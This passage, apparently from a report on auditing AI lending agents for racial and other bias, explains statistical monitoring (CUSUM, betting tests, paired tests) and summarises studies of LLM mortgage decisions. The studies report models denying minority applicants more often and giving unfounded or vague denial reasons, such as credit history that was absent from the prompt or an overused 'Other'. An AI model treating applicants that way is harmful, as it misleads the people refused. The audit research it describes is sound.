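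The most direct remedy is to ask applicants their race. Chen and colleagues point out that American lenders may do this if answering is voluntary and the answers are used only to check compliance. Volunteers may differ from other applicants, but even a few thousand answers would let a lender measure how often BISG mislabels its customers and whether those errors make the gap look larger or smaller.

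## Detecting a change in bias over time

A gap calculated from a decision log describes the agent that made those decisions. By the time an auditor reports it, the bank may be using a different model, with different instructions, for different applicants. The auditor therefore has to repeat the comparison as new cases arrive, which is difficult because detecting a real change takes many cases and frequent checks produce false alarms.

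### Why an audit goes out of date

An agent's behaviour can change over time without anyone at the bank intending it. The supplier may replace the model or alter the system around it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list changes that suppliers can make without changing the model's name, including changes to hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools and the routing of requests between models. They examined nine suppliers and found that none published enough information for an outsider to verify that the model it served was the one it had evaluated.

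The bank also makes its own changes. If it gives the first agent a new tool for reading bank statements, and the tool handles salaries better than payments from delivery companies, applicants like the courier will start to lose out even though the model is the same. Applicants change too. A recession or an advertising campaign can bring in people with different finances, so a gap can widen even though the agent applies the same standard.

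Past decisions also affect who applies next and how creditworthy they appear. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that tries to approve eligible applicants from two groups at equal rates. In doing so, it may lend to more people in the disadvantaged group who can't repay. Their defaults lower the group's average credit score, which makes its next applicants look riskier. Refusals can also raise a group's approval rate without the agent becoming more lenient, because people with weak finances may stop applying if they hear that it turns down applicants like them.

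### How much deployed models change

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on venture capital. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) gave language models a start-up pitch and asked whether to invest and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

Of the four models in the first round, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that customers would expect to stay the same. The prompts were identical, but the pattern of preferences had changed. The advantage of founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested, and a 0.30 advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. The model showed no detectable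 change over the following five weeks. The evidence for a shift in the overall pattern is fairly strong (p = 0.005), but no single preference changed significantly once Facchini allowed for the nine comparisons and the small number of names. Facchini also had no record from OpenAI confirming which model answered in 2025.

Replacement models sometimes differed in the form of their bias as well as its size. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, while its 2026 successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the elite advantage shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that bias was falling.

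All 16 runs on the original pitch favored elite universities. An old audit may therefore still show where to look for bias, even if its figures are no longer accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much bias would drift in lending, and it tested degrees, which are not a protected characteristic.

Facchini also found that suppliers' stated notice periods before retiring a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model in the study, although both had promised six in their general policies.

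Other studies support the broad finding, though their tasks are less similar to lending. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) asked five generations of OpenAI models to invent people and found that most biases decreased up to GPT-4o but often rebounded in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

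Some apparent drift is only ordinary variation in a language model's answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured this variation by resubmitting identical prompts. Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% to 98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, but a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. An auditor needs a similar figure for the bank's agent before treating a changed answer as evidence of an update.

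A much cheaper technique can show when a model has changed, though not whether it has become more biased. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers serve their models, and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none at OpenAI. This doesn't contradict Facchini's result, because most of Facchini's year came after their tracking ended. At GPT-4.1 prices, the method costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, so a bank could run it constantly and repeat its fairness tests whenever the probabilities shift. However, only 23% of the endpoints on a large marketplace for models returned the probabilities the method needs.

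No published study appears to have tracked how a deployed lending agent treats different groups over time. Facchini tested single answers from models rather than agents with tools. *GPF-LiveNews* (2026) proposes repeated checks on how models frame the news for different groups. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, monitors agents by comparing measures such as cost and user feedback with their recent averages, but the experiments don't track outcomes by group. Shukla also reviewed a bank's trial of agents that draft credit-risk memos and found reports of faster decisions but nothing about fairness. The methods below are well understood in statistics but largely untested on agents.

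### Fast and slow signals

The lender can see approvals, prices, loan amounts and referrals to an employee as soon as the agent acts. These show that treatment has changed, but not whether the change was justified. Defaults and upheld complaints provide more evidence about that, but they arrive months later because a borrower has to miss several payments before the lender records a default, and someone has to investigate a complaint before it can be upheld.

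Suppose an agent becomes stricter with minority applicants, so that their default rate falls from 6% to 4% while other borrowers' rate stays at 6%. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 1,860 loans in each group. If the bank makes 55 loans a week to minority applicants, it needs 34 weeks to make that many and perhaps another year to see whether the last borrowers repay. The change would have been in effect for about 20 months before the bank could detect it from default data.

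An auditor can use the fast signals to raise an alarm and the slow ones to judge what caused it. But she can't wait for defaults before investigating, because people the agent wrongly refused never appear in the repayment data.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Even the fast signals take time to accumulate. Suppose an agent approves 60% of applicants from both the majority and the minority, until an update lowers the minority's rate to 55%. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual formula for the number of applicants needed from each group is:

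n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 1,530, so at 100 minority applicants a week, the auditor must wait more than 15 weeks. By then the agent will have refused about 77 people whom it would have approved before the update, and the test still has a one-in-five chance of missing the gap.

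| Minority approval rate after the update | Applicants needed per group | Weeks at 100 minority applicants a week | Extra denials by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 4 | 39 |
| 55% | 1,530 | 15 | 77 |
| 58% | 9,490 | 95 | 190 |

Halving the gap in denial rates between groups roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so roughly twice as many extra denials occur before anyone detects it.

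Using more data on the majority can shorten the wait. If the bank receives 400 majority applicants a week and the auditor uses them all, she needs only about 970 minority applicants, which takes just under ten weeks. Even more majority data would help only a little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small minority sample.

### Why weekly tests raise false alarms

An auditor who doesn't want to wait 15 weeks might test each week's new cases. If the agent is fair, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one week out of twenty on average. That makes 2.6 false alarms in an average year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. With 100 applicants from each group in a week, the test has only about an 11% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 55%. An alarm is therefore only about twice as likely when the agent is biased as when it is fair.

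The auditor could instead test all the cases since the start of the year, adding new ones each week. Successive tests then share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm over the year is lower, about one in three. That chance keeps rising for as long as she continues testing.

A common correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 52 tests of separate weeks, each test would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which keeps the risk of any false alarm during the year below 5%. But each test would then have only about a 0.5% chance of detecting the fall. It is better to accumulate evidence across weeks, using a method that accounts for repeated testing.

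### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a machine starts producing faulty parts. The simplest chart plots a figure each week and raises an alarm if it falls outside fixed limits, often three standard deviations from normal. With 100 minority applicants a week and a usual approval rate of 60%, the lower limit would be about 45%. The chart would quickly catch a collapse in approvals but could take years to catch a fall to 55%.

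The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it adds up small shortfalls. The auditor first chooses an allowance, usually half the change she wants to detect. For a fall of five approvals per 100 applicants, the allowance is 2.5. Each week she updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 60 − approvals − 2.5)

If the agent approves 57, 54, 61 and 52 of its 100 minority applicants in four successive weeks, the total goes from 0 to 0.5, 4, 0.5 and 6. While the approval rate is 60%, subtracting the allowance each week usually brings the total back to zero. Once the rate falls to 55%, the total rises by an average of 2.5 a week until it crosses the alarm threshold.

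*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) lists two standard measures of such a method, the average run length (how long it runs before a false alarm) and the average detection delay. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) notes that the allowance and threshold together set the balance between them. A standard approximation gives the following figures for this example.

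| Alarm threshold | Average time before a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a fall to 55% | Extra denials during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 4.4 weeks | 22 |
| 15 | 2.5 years | 6.4 weeks | 32 |
| 20 | 7.5 years | 8.4 weeks | 42 |
| 25 | 22 years | 10.4 weeks | 52 |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst spends a day reading recent refusals, a threshold of 10 makes sense, because detecting a change four weeks sooner is worth a false alarm every ten months. If the bank takes the agent out of service, it will want a threshold of 20 or more. It could also use both thresholds, starting with a review at the lower one and suspending the agent only if the total keeps rising to the higher one.

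These delays are shorter than the 15 weeks calculated earlier mainly because the chart assumes that the auditor knows the normal approval rate exactly. In practice she has to estimate it, and an estimate from 1,000 past cases can easily be 1.5 points too high. With a threshold of 20, that error alone would reduce the average time before a false alarm from 7.5 years to about 15 months. The calculation also assumes that weekly results are independent and that only the agent can lower the approval rate. If the bank tightens its policy for everyone, the chart will raise an alarm even though the agent still treats the groups alike. To avoid this, an auditor can replace the fixed figure of 60 with the number of approvals expected from the majority's rate that week among applicants of similar risk, but she would then need to recalculate the threshold to account for the extra uncertainty.

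Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found a similar weakness when they used CUSUM to track gaps in error rates between groups of simulated patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which patients the simulation happened to produce than on the disease. They conclude that a threshold tuned on one set of patients doesn't transfer to another. A bank should therefore be wary of a supplier's default threshold and test its own on several periods of past data.

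### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that an auditor can check after every case without increasing the risk of a false alarm. They imagine a sceptic who bets that an agent is unfair. She starts with a stake of 1 and takes applicants in pairs, one from each group. Before seeing each pair of decisions, she chooses the size of her bet, λ. The stake then changes as follows:

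new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (a − b)]

Here a is 1 if the agent approved the majority applicant and 0 if it refused, and b is defined the same way for the minority applicant. If λ is 0.1, the stake grows by 10% when the agent approves only the majority applicant, shrinks by 10% when it approves only the minority applicant, and stays the same when it treats both alike. A negative λ is a bet that the agent favours the minority.

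When both groups have the same approval rate, gains and losses balance on average, so the expected stake stays at 1 however the sceptic bets. A stake that can't go below zero and has an expected value of 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if she checks after every pair for years.

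When there is a gap, a well-chosen bet makes the stake grow exponentially on average. Chugg and colleagues set λ with a rule that starts at zero and adjusts the bet after each result, never risking more than half the stake. For approval rates of 60% and 55%, the best fixed bet is about 0.10, and with it the stake would reach 20 after about 1,170 pairs on average, or 12 weeks. An auditor would need longer in practice because she doesn't know the best bet in advance.

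The researchers compared betting with an ordinary test repeated after each batch of cases, using data on credit defaults, census records and health insurance. Without correction, the ordinary test raised false alarms far more often than its stated rate allowed. With a correction that halved the permitted error rate at each new test, it usually took longer than betting to find the unfair model. In another experiment, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. Even the corrected test sometimes exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in this experiment, while betting stayed within it.

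Betting on raw approval rates can still mislead a lender. If the groups differ in risk, as in the earlier example with rates of 60% and 48%, the stake will reach 20 even if the agent treats applicants of equal risk alike. The auditor can pair applicants from the same risk band, or allow a tolerance for the gap in approval rates. To allow a tolerance, she splits the stake equally between two bets, one that the majority's advantage exceeds the tolerance and one that the minority's does, and raises the alarm if either half grows 40-fold.

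A tolerance makes detection slower, because the time needed depends on how far the gap exceeds it. Finding a 5-point gap takes about six times as long with a 3-point tolerance as with no tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports the same problem with a different sequential test, which collects cases until it can classify a model as compliant or in violation. When the gap was close to the tolerance, the test often ran out of cases before reaching a verdict. A regulator that sets a tolerance should therefore also say what a lender must do while the result is undecided.

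The betting test works best for a gap that persists once it opens. It may miss a gap that closes after a month. A long fair period can also shrink the sceptic's stake, so that she has to recover her losses before she can raise an alarm.

One solution is to start a new bet at every step and track whichever has grown most. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that this is a form of CUSUM. With a fixed bet size, it is the same as topping the stake up to 1 whenever it falls below, much as ordinary CUSUM resets its total to zero whenever it would go negative. The top-ups change the guarantee, because even a fair agent will eventually cause a false alarm. *E-detectors* (2022) shows how to control the average time before one, without assuming that cases are independent. To guarantee an average of at least 5,200 pairs before a false alarm,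 a year's worth in this example, the auditor sets the threshold at 5,200 rather than 20. With the best fixed bet, detecting a change would then take up to about 33 weeks on average. The guarantee is conservative, and a threshold based on simulations could be lower, but its reliability would depend on how realistic the simulations were.

### Running estimates of the gap

An alarm doesn't show how large the gap is. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) designed monitors that estimate a fairness measure after every decision and give a range around the estimate. In lending, such a monitor might put the gap in approval rates at between 2 and 9 percentage points, and the range would narrow as cases accumulated.

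They offer two kinds of guarantee. A pointwise 95% guarantee means that at any one moment chosen in advance, the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap. A uniform 95% guarantee means there is at least a 95% chance that every range, from the first decision onwards, contains the true gap. Uniform ranges are wider, but an auditor who wants to act as soon as zero falls outside the range needs them. With pointwise ranges, she would have the same problem as with weekly tests.

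Both kinds of monitor assume that the chances of each event, such as an approval for a given type of applicant, stay fixed. When some of the factors affecting those chances are hidden from the monitor, the system must also have run long enough to settle into a steady pattern. These monitors are therefore better at measuring a stable bias than at finding a new one. If an agent is fair for 50 weeks and then has a 5-point gap for 10 weeks, the average gap over the whole period is only 0.8 points. An auditor could restart the monitor after each known update, but that wouldn't help with unannounced updates.

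The 2023 monitor from Henzinger and colleagues tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores as a bank's lending changes them. The monitor needs a rule for how each event changes the average. In their example, a repaid loan adds one point to the borrower's score and a default subtracts one, so in a group of 10,000 people each event moves the average by 0.0001. The monitor removes these known changes from past observations, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, and adds the changes back to estimate the current average.

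In simulations, the monitor's estimates closely followed the true difference. The simulations also showed that a bank that tried to give creditworthy people in both groups equal chances could leave a wider gap in scores than one that only maximised its profit. The monitor makes no assumptions about how the bank decides, but it needs the correct rule for how scores change, and real scores also change because of rent arrears, job losses and other lenders. It also assumes that applicants are a random sample of their group and that repayment is known immediately, which is rarely true of loans. Its ranges have only the pointwise guarantee.

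To try such methods, a bank would need software that runs them on live decisions. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *FairMon* that existing monitoring tools were not built for this, and present a tool that lets auditors write fairness measures as formulas and apply them to a stream of decisions.

### Small and overlapping groups

An agent can become biased against a small group, such as minority women over 60, while the approval rates for all women and for all minority applicants hardly change. To detect this, an auditor has to monitor the small group separately. If ten people from the group apply each week rather than 100, detecting a fall in their approval rate from 60% to 55% takes about 153 weeks, or nearly three years. By then there will have been about 77 extra denials, the same as with 100 applicants a week, but the bank may have replaced the agent several times.

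Monitoring many groups also produces more false alarms. Six ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands make 36 combinations. Testing each once at the 5% level gives roughly an 84% chance of at least one false alarm, even before the auditor repeats the tests. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) therefore calls for correcting for multiple testing both across subgroups and over time. Correcting for the 36 groups alone raises the required sample from 1,530 to about 3,180 applicants in each group being compared, which would take about six years to collect at ten a week.

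An auditor can reduce the burden by choosing a few groups to monitor in advance, perhaps those for whom earlier audits found problems or who depend on documents that the agent reads badly. She can also combine data from several products if they use the same agent. But she could then miss a bias that affects only an unmonitored group or a single product.

Reports should state the smallest gap the monitor could reliably have found. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit that finds nothing may have had too few people in a group. With 520 applicants a year from a small group and 520 from a comparison group, a single test has an 80% chance of finding a gap only if the gap is about 8.6 percentage points or more. A report of "no significant difference" would then be consistent with a fall in approvals from 60% to 55%.

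## Tests that change one detail of an application

In a paired test, an auditor submits two versions of a case that differ only in a detail linked to a protected group, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. If the agent consistently treats one version worse, the detail must be the cause. Paired tests therefore give the most direct evidence of disparate treatment, whereas a gap between groups in a decision log may reflect other differences between their applicants.

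### From housing testers to language models

Investigators first ran these tests with people. Two testers of different races but with similar finances and needs visit the same property broker, then compare the homes and areas the broker suggested. According to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), enforcement of American law against racial steering (guiding buyers towards areas based on their race) has historically relied on such visits. Economists adapted the method to hiring. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with matched résumés under names that suggested a white or a Black applicant, and the résumés with white-sounding names received more callbacks.

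Human testers cost money, and no two behave identically. An AI agent can process thousands of pairs of applications overnight, and it can't compare the versions if each runs in a separate session. The auditor still has to choose the detail carefully. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that a name that signals race also signals social class, so a gap in the agent's decisions between names reflects everything the names suggest. An auditor should use many names for each group and check that no single name accounts for the result.

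### McNemar's test

Suppose an agent processes 1,000 pairs of loan applications. In each pair, one version has a name common in a minority group and the other has a name common in the majority.

| | Majority version denied | Majority version approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Minority version denied** | 370 | 60 |
| **Minority version approved** | 30 | 540 |

In 910 pairs the agent reached the same decision twice, so those pairs say nothing about which name it favours. McNemar's test uses only the 90 pairs that split. If the name made no difference, about half of them should go each way. The test statistic is:

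(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

A statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a statistic of at least 10 about 0.2% of the time. The denial rates differ by (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 4.8 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. The agent denied 43% of the minority versions and 40% of the majority versions. If these had been 2,000 unrelated people, the equivalent statistic would have been 1.9, too low for the auditor to rule out chance.

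Names can affect decisions even when the statistic is zero. If the minority name does better in 45 pairs and worse in another 45, the gap disappears, but 9% of applicants would still get a different answer under another name. The agent might be erratic, or it might penalise minority names on weak applications and favour them on strong ones. To tell which, the auditor can submit some applications twice unchanged. If the identical copies almost always get the same decision, the name is affecting decisions in both directions.

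Random variation can look like bias when an auditor compares more than two groups, a mistake Morla and colleagues made in an early draft. They divided the difference between the highest and lowest scores across six groups by the difference between two identical runs, and read the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But the range of six random numbers is usually wider than the difference between two, and they later proved that the ratio would average about 2.25 without any bias if the noise follows a bell curve. A fair test compares the range across the six groups with the range across six identical runs. Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle the group labels within each set of matched applications many times and see how often the shuffled labels produce a gap between group averages as large as the real one.

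### Running pairs every week

A firm can use the paired test for routine monitoring by running it on a copy of its live system. The copy needs the same model version, instructions, tools and lending policy, but it must not send notices, move money or leave enquiries on anyone's credit file. Its tools can return stored data, such as a saved credit report.

Each week the firm draws a sample of recent applications and removes the real identities. It makes two versions of each application with different names. The name has to match everywhere it appears, including on bank statements and in emails, because a mismatch could look like fraud. The firm then runs the versions in random order, in separate sessions with no shared memory. The test log should keep the intermediate outputs as well as the decision. In the courier's case, these would include the income the first agent entered and the number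 of documents it requested. For outputs such as interest rates, the auditor can calculate the difference within each pair and average it across all pairs.

If about 9% of pairs get different decisions, as in the example, the firm needs roughly 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, and about 280 for a 5-point gap. With live applications, detecting a 5-point gap took 1,530 people from each group and more than 15 weeks. A firm could run 280 pairs in one night, before an update reaches any customer. The firm also doesn't have to wait for enough minority applicants, which helps most with small groups.

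Repeating the test every week makes false alarms more likely, and the sequential methods already described solve this problem. The betting test suits matched pairs particularly well. With the split above, the best fixed bet is a third of the stake, and the sceptic's stake would reach 20 after about 590 pairs on average.

Each week, the firm should repeat some pairs from earlier weeks and add some new ones. If the results on the old pairs shift, the system has changed. New pairs keep the test relevant as products and applicants change. Simple tests are rarely too expensive. Morla and colleagues' benchmark costs less than $10 per model to run, although agents that make many tool calls would cost more to test.

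### The first experiments on mortgages

The early lending experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their figures are not a guide to current systems. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real American mortgage applications from 2022 and made 6,000 versions by giving each application every combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. They then repeated the test with less obvious signals of race.

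| What differed between versions | Black applicants' approval rate | Black applicants' interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with a large or small Black population | No clear difference | 0.06 points higher |

In the test that stated race outright, being identified as Black reduced an applicant's chance of approval by as much as a drop of about 120 points in a white applicant's credit score. The penalty was larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the gap in approvals was 13.3 percentage points, and the higher interest rate would have cost a typical borrower about $35,700 over 30 years. All eight models that Bowen and colleagues tested recommended higher rates for Black applicants, but not all recommended approving them less often, so an audit of approvals alone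 would have missed some of the bias.

In slides of the same title, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) checked whether risk could explain the penalty by matching 1,000 approved loans to records of missed payments. When the model was given the borrowers' actual race, it recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers with similar credit measures. Without that information, there was no clear gap in the recommended rates. Black borrowers did not miss payments noticeably more often, but the margin of error was about 8 points either way, so this is weak evidence that the groups were equally risky.

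*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2024) tested five open models on 197 simulated mortgage applications. When the prompt stated race, Black applicants' average rates were 0.05 to 0.32 points higher, depending on the model. When the prompt named a university instead (Howard or Brigham Young), the gaps were 0.01 to 0.16 points. Howard is historically Black, but almost all Brigham Young students are members of the Latter-day Saints church, so religion may explain part of the gap between the universities.

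The amount of other information in the prompt also changed the answer. Given only race and a credit score, the model Command R offered Black applicants rates almost a point lower. With income, debts and loan size added, it offered them rates 0.23 points higher. A Mistral model produced a gap twice as large when told in its instructions that it was a white loan officer as when told that it was a Black one. Testing the bare model is therefore a poor substitute for testing the firm's system with its own instructions and documents.

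Data from real lenders offer a rough benchmark for these gaps. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper on the Philadelphia Fed's website, estimates that the racial gap in denial rates is 1 to 2 percentage points after accounting for observed risk.

### A 2026 audit of denial reasons

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published test of a proxy in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They left race out of the prompt and changed the neighbourhood. They used real 2023 mortgage applications from five states that lenders had denied, all from census tracts that were majority-Black, majority-Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. For each application, they found a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar average income. They submitted the application twice, changing only the tract's relative income and minority share. The applicant's income, loan,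 debts and down payment stayed the same.

This produced 8,373 pairs. Four small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, judged every pair under four sets of instructions, making 267,936 decisions in all. Agarwal and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each of 15 combinations of state and group and corrected for the number of tests.

| Model | Combinations with a significantly higher denial rate for minority tracts (of 15) | Largest significant gap | Combinations with significantly more denial reasons for minority tracts (of 15) |
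|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 15 | 20.6 points | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance | 13 | 13.6 points | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 | 11 | 6.2 points | 8 |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.3 points | 12 |

The 20.6-point gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama 3.1 denied about 55% of applications with their original neighbourhood and 34% when the neighbourhood was changed to a white one. Extra training on finance, in a version of the model called Llama-Open-Finance, reduced the average gap from 12.0 points to 8.8.

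An audit of approvals would miss the differences in the last column. For pairs in which a model denied both versions, Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons the model selected from the nine standard codes that American mortgage lenders report. Mistral denied the two versions almost equally often but gave more reasons for the minority tract. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.5 reasons, compared with 2.6 for the other version. It also cited "Other", which gives a rejected applicant nothing to correct or dispute, in 51% of cases, compared with 8%.

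Some of the extra reasons had no basis in the application. Llama 3.1 cited collateral for 40% of the New York applications with their Hispanic tracts and 25% of the same applications with white ones, although the loan was the same share of the property's value. Llama-Open-Finance cited credit history more often for minority tracts in seven combinations, though the prompt contained no credit history. The models were not copying the original lenders' reasons either. Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of reasons that the model and lender shared by the number that either gave, and the averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with the lender on the minority-tract version, which was the one the lender had seen. The applicant would receive these reasons whether or not they reflect the real cause of the model's decision.

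The audit is strong evidence that these models respond to neighbourhood, but the gaps may not be the same size at a real lender. Tract income could differ by up to 10% within a pair, so a small part of the effect may be a response to income. A third version that changed only the minority share would have separated the two effects. The prompt also stated the minority share as a percentage, which is a much clearer signal than the address a lending agent would normally see. It omitted credit scores and savings, so the models had less relevant information. Because real lenders had denied every application, the sample consisted of weak or borderline cases, where Bowen and colleagues found the largest penalties.

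Other work on the same model suggests that results depend heavily on the signal used. Morla and colleagues found no significant lending gap in Llama 3.1 when they changed only the applicant's name, though they used just 12 loan profiles. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) likewise found no difference by name in the mortgage decisions of Google's Gemma 3, using 1,500 pairs. A lender that tested only names could reasonably conclude that such a model was fair, then get a very different result after giving it neighbourhood data.

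### Instructions to avoid bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Bowen and colleagues found that adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's gap in approvals and cut its gap in interest rates by about 60%. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%.

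Agarwal and colleagues got much less consistent results from three separate instructions to the model: to obey ECOA and not discriminate, to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, and to act as a fair-lending examiner. The table gives the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points.

| Model | No instruction | Obey ECOA | Ignore neighbourhood | Act as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
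| Llama-Open-Finance | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

No instruction helped every model, and the examiner role made three of the four worse. The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for denials. When told to obey ECOA, Qwen2.5 gave fewer specific reasons for minority tracts but cited "Other" more often in all 15 combinations. For Black tracts in Illinois, it cited "Other" in 68% of denials, compared with 42% for the white versions. Across the four models, the number of combinations in which "Other" was cited significantly more often for minority tracts rose from 20 to 35.

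The result may differ from Bowen and colleagues' because the models were smaller or because the prompts indicated race differently. A model can easily disregard a line that states the applicant's race, but a neighbourhood's minority share is harder to separate from ordinary facts about a property. Agarwal and colleagues also prompted every model in a format it was not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. Still, Morla and colleagues cite similar results from hiring, where Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions worked in simple prompts but failed when realistic detail was added.

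Cook and Kazinnik argue that instructions may mask bias without removing it. They adjusted the models' internal calculations to weaken the representation of race, which reduced the gaps by about a third on average. A bank that rents its model from a supplier can't do this because it doesn't have access to the model's internals. It can still use an instruction, as long as it reruns its paired tests afterwards and checks prices and reasons as well as approvals.

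### Bias among several agents

When several agents share a decision, testing each one separately may not predict how they behave together. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* with 20 groups of three different language models. Each group judged whether bank customers were poor credit risks or whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The models either read and responded to one another's answers from the start or each wrote a draft alone first. They could discuss a case for up to five rounds and usually reached full agreement.

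Madigan and colleagues measured bias mainly as differences between men and women in accuracy and error rates, and compared each group of agents with its individual members. Discussion usually reduced bias slightly. The accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the credit data. But results varied widely, and in the worst cases bias rose as much as tenfold. In one group, the members had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 points on their own, but together their gap was 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the format. Another group did better than any of its members in both formats.

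The tenfold figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers compared each group with every member in turn, and a member with a tiny gap on one measure could make the group look much worse by comparison. Grok 4 alone had a gap of about 2 points in precision, the share of positive predictions that were correct, while a group made up of Grok 4 and two other models had a gap of roughly 25 points. But Grok 4 also had the largest accuracy gap of the three models, at 15.8 points, and the group's accuracy gap was only 8 or 10 points.

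The data also represent lending poorly. One dataset contains German bank records published in 1994, with loans in Deutsche marks, and the other covers income and has no loans. The income test included only 488 people. If about a third were women, as in the full dataset, changing the answers for four women would move the accuracy gap by more than 2 points.

Comparing an agent's accuracy for men and women can miss obvious discrimination. Suppose an agent judges 100 men and 100 women, and its only mistakes are to approve ten men who will default and refuse ten women who would repay. It is 90% accurate for both, yet its mistakes favour the men and harm the women. Accuracy can also differ for reasons other than discrimination, for instance because few women in the data earned more than $50,000, which makes their incomes easier to guess. A paired test would avoid this problem by submitting the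 same application twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's.

The experiment supports testing the whole system, but banks are more likely to divide work among agents, as in the courier's application, than to have them debate. When the work is divided, the auditor can first run pairs through the whole system. If the outcomes differ, she can rerun one agent at a time, changing only the group signal that reaches it. This could show, for instance, that the gathering agent records lower incomes under minority names, which a test of the decision agent alone would miss.

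### Newer models, advice and service

There are still few published tests of the strongest models on lending. Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1. They gave each model matched profiles with names suggesting white, Black or Hispanic men and women. Their lending results are complete only for Haiku and Llama 3.1, and neither showed a gap that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But with 12 loan profiles, the test could have detected only a fairly large effect.

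In four of the test settings, Sonnet, Fable and Llama 3.1 did show small effects in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average scores in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one of them, Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. This is the reverse of the usual finding, so an auditor should use a test that can detect bias in either direction. An auditor also can't assume that a newer model has the same bias as GPT-4 Turbo, only smaller.

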